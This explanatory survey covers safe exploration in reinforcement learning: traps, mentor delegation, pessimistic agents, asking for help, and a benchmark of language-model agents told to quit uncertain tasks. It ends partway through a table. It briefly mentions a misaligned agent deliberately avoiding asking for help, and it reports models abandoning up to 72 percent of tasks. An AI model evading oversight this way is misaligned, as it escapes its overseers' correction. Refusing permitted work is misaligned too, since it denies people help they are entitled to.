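The same difficulty arises when the agent knows what it wants but not what an action will do. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 per step by sticking to familiar actions, and there is a lever it has never pulled. In one world, pulling the lever raises its reward to 1 per step from then on. In the other, pulling it destroys the robot, which earns nothing afterwards. Until the robot pulls the lever, it sees exactly the same things in both worlds, so any fixed strategy pulls it after the same number of steps, $k$, in both. Over $T$ steps, the robot's regret, here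 its shortfall from the best policy for the world it is in, is

$$\text{regret if the lever is good} = \frac{k}{2}, \qquad \text{regret if the lever is fatal} = \frac{T-k}{2}$$

If the robot never pulls it, $k = T$. The two regrets always add up to $T/2$, so in at least one of the worlds the robot loses $T/4$ or more, however long it has to learn. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the average regrets still add up to $T/2$.

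*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a harsher version with only two actions. In one world, action $a$ earns 1 per step for as long as the agent keeps choosing it, and action $b$ leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other world, $a$ and $b$ are swapped. The agent has no familiar action to fall back on, and its first action may trap it in the zero-reward state.

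This argument rules out a guarantee of high reward in both worlds, but an agent can sometimes still be safe. In the lever example, the robot can stay safe by never pulling the lever, provided its familiar actions remain safe. An agent may also do well on average if it knows how likely each world is. A meta-RL agent learns these odds from its training tasks. If none of those tasks contained anything like the lever, training gives it no sound basis for deciding whether to pull it.

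Kosoy notes that most theoretical guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid the problem either by assuming that the environment has no traps or by dividing time into episodes, so that a fatal mistake ruins only one episode. The usual meta-RL set-up also uses episodes, so an agent that falls into a pit in its first episode begins the second unharmed.

### What happens to an agent that tries everything

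Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that exploring thoroughly to resolve uncertainty can destroy or incapacitate an agent. They study agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in any environment a computer could simulate, the agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. This definition ignores past mistakes, so an agent trapped in a pit still meets it by doing as well as possible from inside the pit.

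Their main theorem assumes that the real environment never lets the agent approach the maximum possible reward forever. Under that assumption, an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or reach a point where it no longer has any real chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. The researchers call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer destroy itself.

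The proof turns on an imaginary environment. Suppose the agent has tried some sequence of actions ten times and then gives it up. Everything it has seen is consistent with an environment in which the eleventh attempt brings maximum reward forever. An agent that must eventually do well in every computable environment cannot ignore this one, so it has to try again. The same reasoning applies after the eleventh attempt and to every other sequence of actions. If some sequence destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ on each attempt, then

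$$P(\text{the agent survives } n \text{ attempts}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Even with a risk of only one in 1,000, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is less than 0.005 percent.

A Bayes-optimal agent can avoid this outcome because it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives no reward until some unknown time, which may never come, and a reward of 1 after that. Trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so a Bayes-optimal agent explores early. If the action still gives no reward at step 100, trying it again is no longer worth the lost reward.

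A meta-RL agent at best approximates Bayes-optimal behaviour on its training tasks, so the theorem doesn't mean that it is doomed. But it needs a suitable prior to stop exploring in time. If its training tasks contained many useful surprises and no fatal ones, it will have learned to investigate surprises.

### Adding a helper

A mentor who knows which actions are safe can provide information that the agent cannot safely collect itself. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Otherwise, it takes the action it expects to yield the most reward. They prove that the probability of deferring approaches zero, and that Mentee's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's.

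Mentee's test environment was a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20 percent chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee earned more reward than all three and more than the mentor, and handed control to the mentor on about 7 percent of its steps. The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee could still destroy itself while acting on its own if it wrongly believed an action was safe.

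**Delegating until an action is known to be safe.** Kosoy's agent also rules out unsafe actions when it acts on its own. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the world and how an advisor behaves in it. The advisor must never enter a trap and must choose a best long-term action with probability greater than some $\varepsilon$. The agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the advisor would never take that action. If one does, the agent lets the advisor choose instead.

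In the lever example, the advisor would never pull a fatal lever, so any lever it pulls is good. Evidence that a lever is fatal builds up more slowly, as the advisor keeps leaving it alone. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the advisor would leave a good lever alone at most 90 percent of the time. After the advisor has left a lever alone 44 times, the odds that the lever is good have fallen to at most about a hundredth of their original value.

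For an agent with discount factor $\gamma$, Kosoy proves that

$$\text{regret} \le C\left(N^6 \ln N\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + |\mathcal{A}|\right)(\bar{t}+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. Regret here is on a scale from 0 to 1, $C$ is a constant, $N$ is the number of hypotheses, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $\bar{t}$ reflects the cost of mistakes that the agent can recover from. The number of delegations grows roughly as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, which is slow compared with the agent's planning horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

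This shows that learning with few delegations is possible in principle, but the bound is far from practical. With 100 hypotheses, the factor multiplying $C(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ is more than 1,000. If $C$ is about 1, the bound is uninformative unless the agent plans at least a trillion steps ahead. The theorem also requires the number of states to be finite and one of the hypotheses to be true.

**Assuming the worst.** *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers a much larger, possibly infinite, collection of models of the world. At each step, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold $\beta$, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. It hands over to a mentor if the mentor seems likely to do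 much better, or if every policy has a worst-case expected reward of zero.

Two worlds that look identical are a problem for most learners, but this agent makes use of the similarity. Take any event $E$ that has never happened, and imagine a copy of the real world in which all reward stops once $E$ occurs. Until then, no observation can count against the copy. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent always includes the copy among its models, so any action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. This gives the bound

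$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

where $w_E$ is the probability that the agent initially gave to the copy. The designers do not have to describe $E$ or even think of it. But if $w_E$ is one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be one in 100 million.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its need for help approaches zero, but they give no limit on how long this takes. The safety result assumes that the collection contains the real world and the copy. A mentor could still cause $E$, and the agent avoids beneficial new events as well as harmful ones. Exact calculation is feasible only when the collection of models is very simple. A recurrent agent has no such collection, and if its training never included dangerous ice, nothing guarantees that it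 will consider the possibility.

**Asking in unfamiliar situations.** Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid Bayesian calculation altogether. Their agent never finds out how risky an action was. It learns only from seeing what a mentor would do. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet, the agent's overall chance of survival is

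$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \cdots \times \mu_T$$

They first prove that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help on only a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. In their construction, situations fall into many sections, and knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and gets about half of them wrong. If each wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000, the agent's chance of surviving all million steps is below one in 10,000.

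The agent can do better under two further assumptions. The mentor's policy has to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The risk must also satisfy *local generalisation*, which means that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two situations, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and $L$ limits how quickly the risk can change with distance. The agent runs a standard learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's choice. It acts on the prediction if the mentor has recommended the same action in a situation close enough to the current one. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, while the distance rule limits how dangerous each one can be. As the number of steps grows, the agent's extra risk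 compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the total regret compared with the mentor and the total number of questions both grow roughly as

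$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

This grows more slowly than $T$, but only slightly when $n$ is large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent that runs for a million steps would ask on about 3 percent of them if $n = 1$, 18 percent if $n = 3$ and 53 percent if $n = 10$. For a camera image, $n$ would be in the thousands. The researchers say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that data collected beforehand could greatly reduce the need for questions. Meta-training might be one source of such data, though the theorem does not cover it.

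The algorithm must also measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Current detectors are far from this, as the CoinRun experiment with the moved coin shows. A standard detector may treat a coin in the middle of a level as a trivial change, even though the agent can no longer identify its goal.

Practical work has mostly addressed milder mistakes. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to recognise and avoid states they could not get out of alone, such as when an object had been pushed off the table. If a robot reached such a state anyway, it called for help. The method reduced the need for human intervention during training, but it works only if someone can put the object back.

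Plaut also acknowledges that a human may take too long to respond, so the agent needs something safe to do while it waits. A misaligned agent might deliberately avoid asking for help, so Plaut sees asking as part of training an agent to be uncertain about its objective, rather than as a way to catch an agent that is already misaligned.

When no mentor is available, the agent can decline to act. Plaut describes a 2026 result by Liaw and Plaut for an agent that can either follow its trained policy or switch to a safe fallback that gives zero reward. The agent always uses the fallback beyond a certain distance from its training situations. Within that distance, it follows its policy unless it has enough evidence that the fallback is better. The distance is larger for an agent that will run for longer. The agent's average regret approaches zero if situations arrive independently from a fixed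 distribution and reward never drops suddenly as situations become less familiar. The second condition requires warning signs near danger, such as the draughts around the pits in the first section, so a pit without a draught would violate it.

### Language models told to stop

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested a simple form of declining to act. They gave 12 language models 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test environment in which another language model simulates tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The requests were well-meant but left out important details. For example, a user might ask the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access when it isn't clear which person the user means.

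Each model attempted the tasks under three sets of instructions. The first was the standard prompt, and the second added that the model could quit at any time. The third required the model to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model then scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

Offering the option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The firm instruction raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The table shows results for six of the models, with the standard prompt first and the firm instruction second.

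| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit under the firm instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 on average, and the six open-weight models gained about 0.15. Some of the open-weight models almost never quit, whatever the instruction. GPT-5 was already safer than most of the others under the standard prompt, and it improved further while quitting only one task in eight.

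Quitting requires a model to tell when it is unsure, and other work by Plaut suggests that models have at least some of the information they need to do this. In a study of 15 models answering multiple-choice questions, a model's chosen answer was more likely to be right when the model gave it a higher probability. This held even for chat models, whose probabilities did not match how often they were right. For example, a model that gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one is badly calibrated, but its probabilities still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

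The loss of helpfulness was small, but most of the models scored only about 1 out of 3 to begin with, so they had little to lose by quitting. GPT-4o still lost more than a quarter of its score. The researchers also used a version of ToolEmu designed to make failures likely, so the results do not show how often the same instruction would make a model abandon harmless tasks. Plaut adds that the experiment covers a single benchmark and can't separate the effect of quitting from that of simply reminding the model about safety.

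The risks in these tasks were also of familiar kinds. Language models' training data includes many accounts of misdirected payments and strangers with door codes, so they can recognise an ambiguous name as a warning. A new kind of danger might come without a warning like this. A model that followed the instruction literally would then have to quit almost every task, because it can rarely rule out every harm that nobody has thought of.

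## Can an agent learn to treat the unfamiliar as dangerous?

An agent may not recognise a new kind of danger, but it could still notice that its surroundings are unfamiliar and act more carefully as a result. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to teach this in meta-training by changing the experience the agent learns from. They start from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between *risk*, where the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and *ambiguity*, where the probabilities are unknown.

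### Boxes of marbles

An agent sees two transparent boxes, each holding ten marbles. It chooses a box and receives the payoff of one random marble from it. A green marble is worth 1, a red one −1 and a white one 0. The agent doesn't know what a blue marble is worth. The table shows which box different agents choose in three cases from Grau-Moya and colleagues.

| Agent | Known mixtures averaging −0.4 or 0.4 | All white, or half red and half green | All white, or all blue |
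|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises average payoff, no prior for blue | 0.4 | Indifferent | Undefined |
| Maximises average payoff, with a prior for blue | 0.4 | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Risk-averse, with a prior for blue | 0.4 | White | White |
| Ambiguity-averse | 0.4 | Indifferent | White |

Only the ambiguity-averse agent is indifferent between the known gamble and a sure 0 but turns down the blue marbles.

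The prior in the table gives each blue marble equal chances of paying −1, 0 or 1, so a draw from the blue box has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2/3. The red and green box has the same mean but a variance of 1, so a risk-averse agent with this prior would prefer the blue box. An ambiguity-averse agent would prefer the red and green box because it knows the odds there.

People often behave like the ambiguity-averse agent. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds equal numbers of red and green marbles and another holds an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to draw from the known urn whether green or red wins. No single prior explains both choices, because someone who avoids the unknown urn when green wins should believe that it is mostly red, and should then choose it when red wins. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) note in a survey of this research that such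 choices conflict with the idea that probabilities can represent people's uncertain beliefs.

One way to model these choices is to give the agent a set $\Delta$ of priors instead of one, and let it judge each action by the least favourable:

$$Q(a) = \min_{p \in \Delta} \mathbb{E}_p[r \mid a]$$

If the blue box averages −0.5 under one prior, 0 under another and 0.5 under a third, the agent values it at the minimum, −0.5, and takes the white box. As the agent learns what reward blue marbles give, these averages move closer together, so the minimum matters less and ambiguity gradually becomes risk.

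### Tilting the environment against the agent

Grau-Moya and colleagues use separate methods for risk and ambiguity. To make an agent averse to risk, they leave its objective alone and change how often things go wrong in training. Let $T(o \mid a)$ be the real probability of outcome $o$ after action $a$, and let $V(o)$ be the agent's current estimate of how good that outcome is. The training environment instead uses the probabilities

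$$\rho(o \mid a) = \frac{T(o \mid a)\,e^{\beta V(o)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes them sum to 1. With a negative $\beta$, outcomes that the agent rates as bad become more common. An agent that learns average values in this environment ends up with

$$Q(a) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid a)\,V(o) \approx \mathbb{E}_T[V(o)] + \beta\,\text{Var}_T[V(o)]$$

This is the simple model of risk aversion introduced earlier. The approximation is good only when $\beta$ is close to zero, and it can be far off for rare disasters.

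Suppose an action leads to an outcome worth −10 with probability 0.001 and an outcome worth 0 otherwise. With $\beta = -1$, the bad outcome gets a weight of $0.001 \times e^{10}$, or about 22, and the harmless one gets a weight of 0.999. The bad outcome's probability in training rises to about 96 percent, and the action's value falls to −9.57. The approximation gives a value of −0.11.

Because the algorithm can't reweight every possible outcome in practice, it draws a few from the real distribution and picks one, favouring the bad ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues used ten samples, so a one-in-1,000 outcome is among them only about 1 percent of the time.

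| Training environment | Probability of the bad outcome | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 0.1% | −0.01 |
| Exact tilt | 95.7% | −9.57 |
| Tilt over 10 samples | 1.0% | −0.10 |
| Tilt over 20 samples | 2.0% | −0.20 |

With $N$ samples, the method can make an outcome at most $N$ times as common, much as CVaR at level $\alpha$ can make a task at most $1/\alpha$ times as common. The method would need about 700 samples to include the bad outcome half the time. The tilt also relies on the agent's own estimates, so it does not make a bad outcome more frequent if the agent has not yet learned that the outcome is bad.

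In the tests, agents chose between two boxes of marbles. One box held ten white marbles and the other held one of the 66 possible mixtures of red, white and green. For each value of $\beta$, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five agents and recorded 33,000 choices. With $\beta = -1$, the agents usually took the white box. As $\beta$ rose, they chose the mixed box more often, especially when its payoffs varied a lot. In a second version, the agents could not see into the boxes and had to learn the contents over 20 draws. Agents with $\beta$ at or below zero always began with the box of identical marbles, because one draw reveals everything about it.

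These results show that the tilt can control an agent's attitude to ordinary risks. The rarest colour in any box made up one marble in ten, and ten samples would include it about 65 percent of the time. The tests therefore don't show how well the method works when disasters are much rarer.

### Learning what disagreement leads to

For ambiguity, the agent needs some way to detect that a situation is new. Kenton and colleagues had used an ensemble's disagreement as an alarm. Grau-Moya and colleagues train a second agent, the *top policy*, to decide what to do about the disagreement:

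```
train 20 recurrent agents separately on familiar tasks
freeze their weights
repeat:
    draw a task that is familiar or has one new feature
    at each step:
        collect the 20 agents' value estimates for each action
        give the top policy their mean and spread
        let the top policy choose the action
    adjust the top policy to earn more reward
```

In the marble tests, the 20 agents learned about red, white and green marbles. The top policy then also trained with blue marbles, which the agents had never seen. Yellow marbles appeared only at test time, so they were new to both the agents and the top policy.

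The top policy receives only the mean and spread of the 20 agents' value estimates, along with its own memory and its last action and reward. If it also observed the marbles, it could learn that blue is bad, which would not help it with yellow. Without that information, it has to learn a more general rule about what happens when the agents disagree. The method withholds the individual estimates because they too can reveal something about the marbles.

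The spread grew steadily with the number of yellow marbles in a box, but the top policy's response depended on what blue marbles had been worth in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained versions in which a blue marble was worth −1, 0, 1 or 2. When blue had been worth −1, the agent chose the white box more often as the number of yellow marbles in the other box rose. When blue had had a high value, it chose the white box less often as that number rose. The same pattern appeared when the agents had to discover the contents over 20 draws. All versions began with the white box. Those with bad experience of blue then mostly stayed with it, while those with good experience drew more often from the box with yellow marbles.

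The last test took place in a room with 20 marbles scattered over 64 squares. The agent could see two squares in every direction and had 80 steps to collect marbles. Green marbles were worth 1 and red ones −1. Blue marbles, which only the top policy trained on, were worth 1 in one version and −1 in the other. Grau-Moya and colleagues then added grey marbles and tested both versions in 200 random layouts. The agent trained with blue worth 1 picked up more of the grey marbles, and still collected green ones and avoided red ones. The agent trained with blue worth −1 picked up fewer grey marbles and slightly fewer green ones, because steering around both red and grey made the green ones harder to reach.

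The agent therefore avoids new things only if earlier new things gave low rewards. The designers have to choose these earlier examples. In each version of the tests, every blue marble was worth the same amount, but real novelties vary in value. Suppose 99 percent of the new objects in training are worth 1 and the rest are worth −50. Their average value is 0.49, so an agent that maximises average reward learns to pick up unfamiliar objects. This is the problem of rare catastrophes again, with harmful novelties as the rare cases. Engineers could make harmful novelties more common in training, but the agent would then pass up more of the useful ones.

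### When the ensemble fails to disagree

The method also needs the agents in the ensemble to agree on familiar tasks and disagree on new ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues expect agreement on familiar tasks because each task distribution has only one Bayes-optimal solution, and all 20 agents should approach it. On new tasks, nothing in training pushes the agents towards the same answer, so their different starting weights should make their answers differ.

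An ensemble may not disagree more in unfamiliar situations, and it may also disagree in familiar ones. In the CoinRun experiment with the moved coin, asking for help when an ensemble disagreed worked no better than asking at random. Agents can also fall short of the Bayes-optimal solution on familiar tasks. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) compared transformers with an exact Bayesian solution on artificial sequences and found that the transformers consistently did worse when many tasks were still plausible. The paper calls this "ambiguity", but the probabilities are known, so in Knight's terms it is risk. If the members of an ensemble erred in different ways, they would disagree in familiar situations that were uncertain, and the top policy could mistake these for new ones.

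A simpler design would use one agent and check how confident it is in its belief. In *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, de Vries, He and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this for recurrent agents that are already trained. They treat the agent's memory as the centre of a bell curve and estimate the curve's width from how strongly the network's output depends on that memory. The curves were narrow, which suggests high confidence, but they did not settle as evidence came in. A well-founded belief would also have settled, so de Vries and colleagues conclude that these agents are overconfident. A single agent's confidence is therefore a poor sign that a situation is familiar.

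Ensembles are still used to detect unfamiliar situations. For example, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an ensemble to predict what an agent's actions will do. It separates the environment's own randomness from uncertainty caused by lack of data, and uses the learned model only where that uncertainty is low enough.

### Preparing for the worst reward models

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2025) takes a different approach, in which the agent needs no practice with novelty. Its agents must also decide what to do when training gives no information about a situation, although they are not meta-RL agents and do not adapt through memory.

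In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and has eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and give a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh stands for asking for help and always gives a reward of 0.25. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters. It gets no reward for these, so it has to rely on what it learned from digits. An ordinary network, which estimates the reward for each action and picks the action with the highest estimate, asked for help with fewer than 2 percent of the clothing pictures.

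The cautious agent starts with 2,000 networks, each trained from different random weights to predict the rewards. They agree about digits, and they agree that asking for help pays 0.25. They disagree about what it would pay to call a boot a "3". The agent then improves its policy by a method called *k-of-N*:

```
repeat 100 times:
    draw N of the reward networks
    work out how well the current policy does under each
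    keep the k networks under which it does worst
    adjust the policy to do better under those k
```

Suppose the networks' estimates for calling the boot a "3" are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They average 0.5, which is above the 0.25 for asking for help, so an ordinary agent guesses "3". The lowest of 20 estimates averages about 0.05, so a 1-of-20 agent asks for help. The lowest five of ten average 0.27, so a 5-of-10 agent still guesses. When $k = N$, the agent averages all the estimates and ignores the disagreement between them. As $N$ grows, the method approaches CVaR at level $k/N$, applied to the networks' estimates instead of to tasks.

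The table shows how often the 1-of-20 agent asked for help. Mohammedalamen and colleagues optimised a separate policy for each picture in one version and a single policy for the whole set in the other.

| Pictures | One at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 89% | 29% |
| Letters | 68% | 6% |
| Familiar digits | 2% | almost never |

When the agent did not ask for help with a letter, the letter was usually one that looks like a digit, such as "o" or "s". All versions named at least 96 percent of the familiar digits correctly.

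The difference between the columns matters for safety. When the agent optimises for the whole set, it looks for networks that give its policy a low average rating over thousands of pictures. A network that rates the policy very badly on one boot may rate it well on a shirt, so the individual dangers partly cancel out. Optimising for each situation separately suits catastrophes better, because they are usually individual events, but the agent must then repeat the calculation whenever it meets something new.

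Asking for help is an easy form of caution to learn because its reward is always the same. A second task had no such option. Naming digit $a$ correctly earned a reward of $a + 1$, and naming it wrongly brought a penalty of $(a + 2)/9$. A random guess loses 0.1 on average for any digit, but higher digits carry higher stakes. Guessing "0" can gain 1 or lose 0.22, while guessing "9" can gain 10 or lose 1.22. When shown clothing, the more robust agents chose lower numbers. A third task brought back the help action but made it the worst choice whenever a signal showed that help was unavailable. The robust agents asked often when help was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and chose low numbers instead.

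Agents have to learn this caution. Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the first task with a little noise in the rewards and less training data. With 1 percent of the digits, the robust agents were no more cautious than the others. The networks had too little training data to consistently predict the steady reward for asking for help, so every option looked uncertain and the agent had no safe one to choose. With 10 percent, the robust agents were cautious again.

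The final task was a driving game. The car earns 1 point for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each space in a ditch, and loses twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. The driver can see two spaces ahead, but the car can travel three spaces per step. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. When they appeared on the road, ordinary agents nearly always kept driving at full speed. The robust agents slowed down, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds, because some of the networks had generalised the penalty for hitting obstacles in a ditch to obstacles on the road. If no network had done this, even a 1-of-20 agent would have had no reason to slow down.

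The method has large practical limits. It assumes the agent knows exactly what its actions will do and is unsure only about their rewards, so it doesn't cover cases like an icy bridge whose effect on the wheels is unknown. It also stores a separate policy for each state and has to evaluate that policy exactly under every sampled network.

### Plants that nobody is watching

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, applied k-of-N to a setting where the agent cannot always see its rewards. A robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one, but sensors report these rewards only in the left half of the room. An ordinary agent that predicts rewards with a neural network learned to water plants properly in both halves. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti in the right half, where the agent lost 1 for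 watering one but never saw the penalty, the same tendency to generalise led it to water the cacti about as often as the plants.

They then put plants and cacti in both halves and added a new kind of plant to the right half only. The agent recognises each kind by a three-digit code: 110 for ordinary plants, 011 for cacti and one of the remaining codes for the new plant. The table compares an ordinary agent with a 1-of-10 agent that uses 500 reward networks.

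| Plant in the right half | Waterings per episode, ordinary agent | 1-of-10 agent, relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plant, 110 | 4.13 | 1.16 |
| New plant, 100 | 4.01 | 0.19 |
| New plant, 111 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| New plant, 010 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Neither agent watered the new plants with codes 001 and 101. The ordinary agent watered plant 100 about as often as ordinary plants, probably because 100 is the code for a cactus with every digit flipped. This agent's behaviour varied widely between training runs, with a 95 percent interval for the average from 0.81 to 8.02. The cautious agent watered plant 100 about a fifth as often and watered the ordinary plants slightly more than before, so its caution was selective. But it still watered plant 100 roughly three times in every four episodes, which would be too often if a single watering were a catastrophe.

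### Is it irrational to avoid ambiguity?

Many economists regard aversion to ambiguity as a mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009) that accepting it as rational means accepting behaviour most economists would consider absurd, such as avoiding information or letting irrelevant past costs affect a decision.

A bet on a fair coin and a marble shows how an agent can come to avoid information. The marble comes from a box with an unknown mixture of red and green. The bet pays 1 if the coin lands heads and the marble is green, or tails and the marble is red. The chance of winning is one half whatever the mixture, so an agent that judges by the worst case values the bet at 0.5 and prefers it to a sure 0.4.

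Now suppose the agent sees the coin before deciding. It needs a green marble if the coin shows heads and a red one if it shows tails. In either case, the worst possibility is that the box has no marbles of the colour it needs, so the bet is now worth 0 to the agent and it takes the 0.4. By its original judgement, it would have been better off not looking, and it would give up as much as 0.1 to avoid seeing the coin. This is worrying because the agent ought to inspect before it acts.

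Grau-Moya and colleagues rely on an argument from Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* Without information, any choice of prior is arbitrary, and Gilboa and colleagues think it more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise. For example, a Bayesian who is asked whether all Cydophines are Abordites, and knows neither word, has to give a probability, such as 50 percent, with no grounds for it. On this view, rationality requires a compromise between consistent choices and justified ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues add that an agent with no justified prior can either fall back on a default policy or build caution into its decision rule.

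The reply is a good argument against acting confidently on an invented prior, but refusing useful information is still a drawback. How much this matters depends on the method. The top policy of Grau-Moya and colleagues has no worst-case rule. It maximises average reward over its training tasks, so it could learn to inspect unfamiliar things if doing so increased reward in those tasks. The k-of-N method is closer to the worst-case rule, so the objection applies to it more strongly, though its designers can make it less pessimistic by raising $k$.

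In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that keeps the worst-case rule but updates its beliefs differently. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy helped develop, lets an agent average over some hypotheses and assume the worst about others. When an observation rules out a possibility, the agent keeps a record of what its plan would have earned there. In the coin example, an agent that sees heads still counts what the bet would have earned on tails. If the box held few green marbles, the bet would have done well on tails, so it is still worth 0.5 overall. The agent keeps the bet, and so has no reason to avoid looking. But its choice now depends on something that did not happen, which seems close to the sensitivity to past costs that Al-Najjar and Weinstein also criticise.

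In a bandit problem with ambiguous payoffs, Aryal and colleagues' agent had lower worst-case regret than ordinary RL agents. But assuming the worst can lead an agent to pass up an ambiguous arm that is actually better. So far the design handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state, so it can't be applied even to the dark room.

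## Does a separate safety component help an agent explore a new task?

An agent that keeps updating its weights on a new task can unlearn safe behaviour, because the same weights encode both how to do the task and how to avoid danger. This is harder to prevent when conditions keep changing. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained walking robots to obey a speed limit while losing and regaining legs, and a robot arm to work without tipping over a coffee mug. Existing methods generally could not both satisfy these constraints and retain earlier tasks.

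Protecting an agent's old knowledge doesn't by itself keep the agent safe. *Elastic weight consolidation* reduces forgetting by penalising changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks. In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), an ordinary RL agent with this protection forgot less than one trained with constrained policy optimisation, but it heavily violated its safety limit. The method preserves only what the agent has learned, and this agent hadn't been trained to respect the limit. When the reward also penalised violations, the agent kept to the limit about as well as the constrained one and still forgot less.

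Another approach is to store knowledge of danger in a separate component that exploration can't overwrite. Most agents built this way adapt by updating their weights, but a similar component can also protect an agent whose weights are frozen.

### A fixed instinct

Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, gave an agent two networks. The policy network learns each new task by trial and error, which involves adding random noise to its actions. The instinct network stays fixed and corrects those actions near hazards. The agent's movement is a mixture of the two:

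$$a = s \odot a_{\text{policy}} + (1 - s) \odot a_{\text{instinct}}$$

The instinct outputs both $a_{\text{instinct}}$ and $s$, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each direction of movement. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. An entry of $s$ near 1 gives the policy control of that direction, and an entry near 0 gives control to the instinct.

The test took place in a flat area with four fixed no-go zones. The agent could sense the zones but not the goal, which was in one of four spots. An evolutionary algorithm chose the instinct's weights and the policy's starting weights. In each generation, 480 agents learned all four goals, and the algorithm then made slightly altered copies of the best tenth. An agent lost 10 points for every step in a no-go zone, even while it was still learning.

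| Agent | Average violations | Distance score (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy with instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
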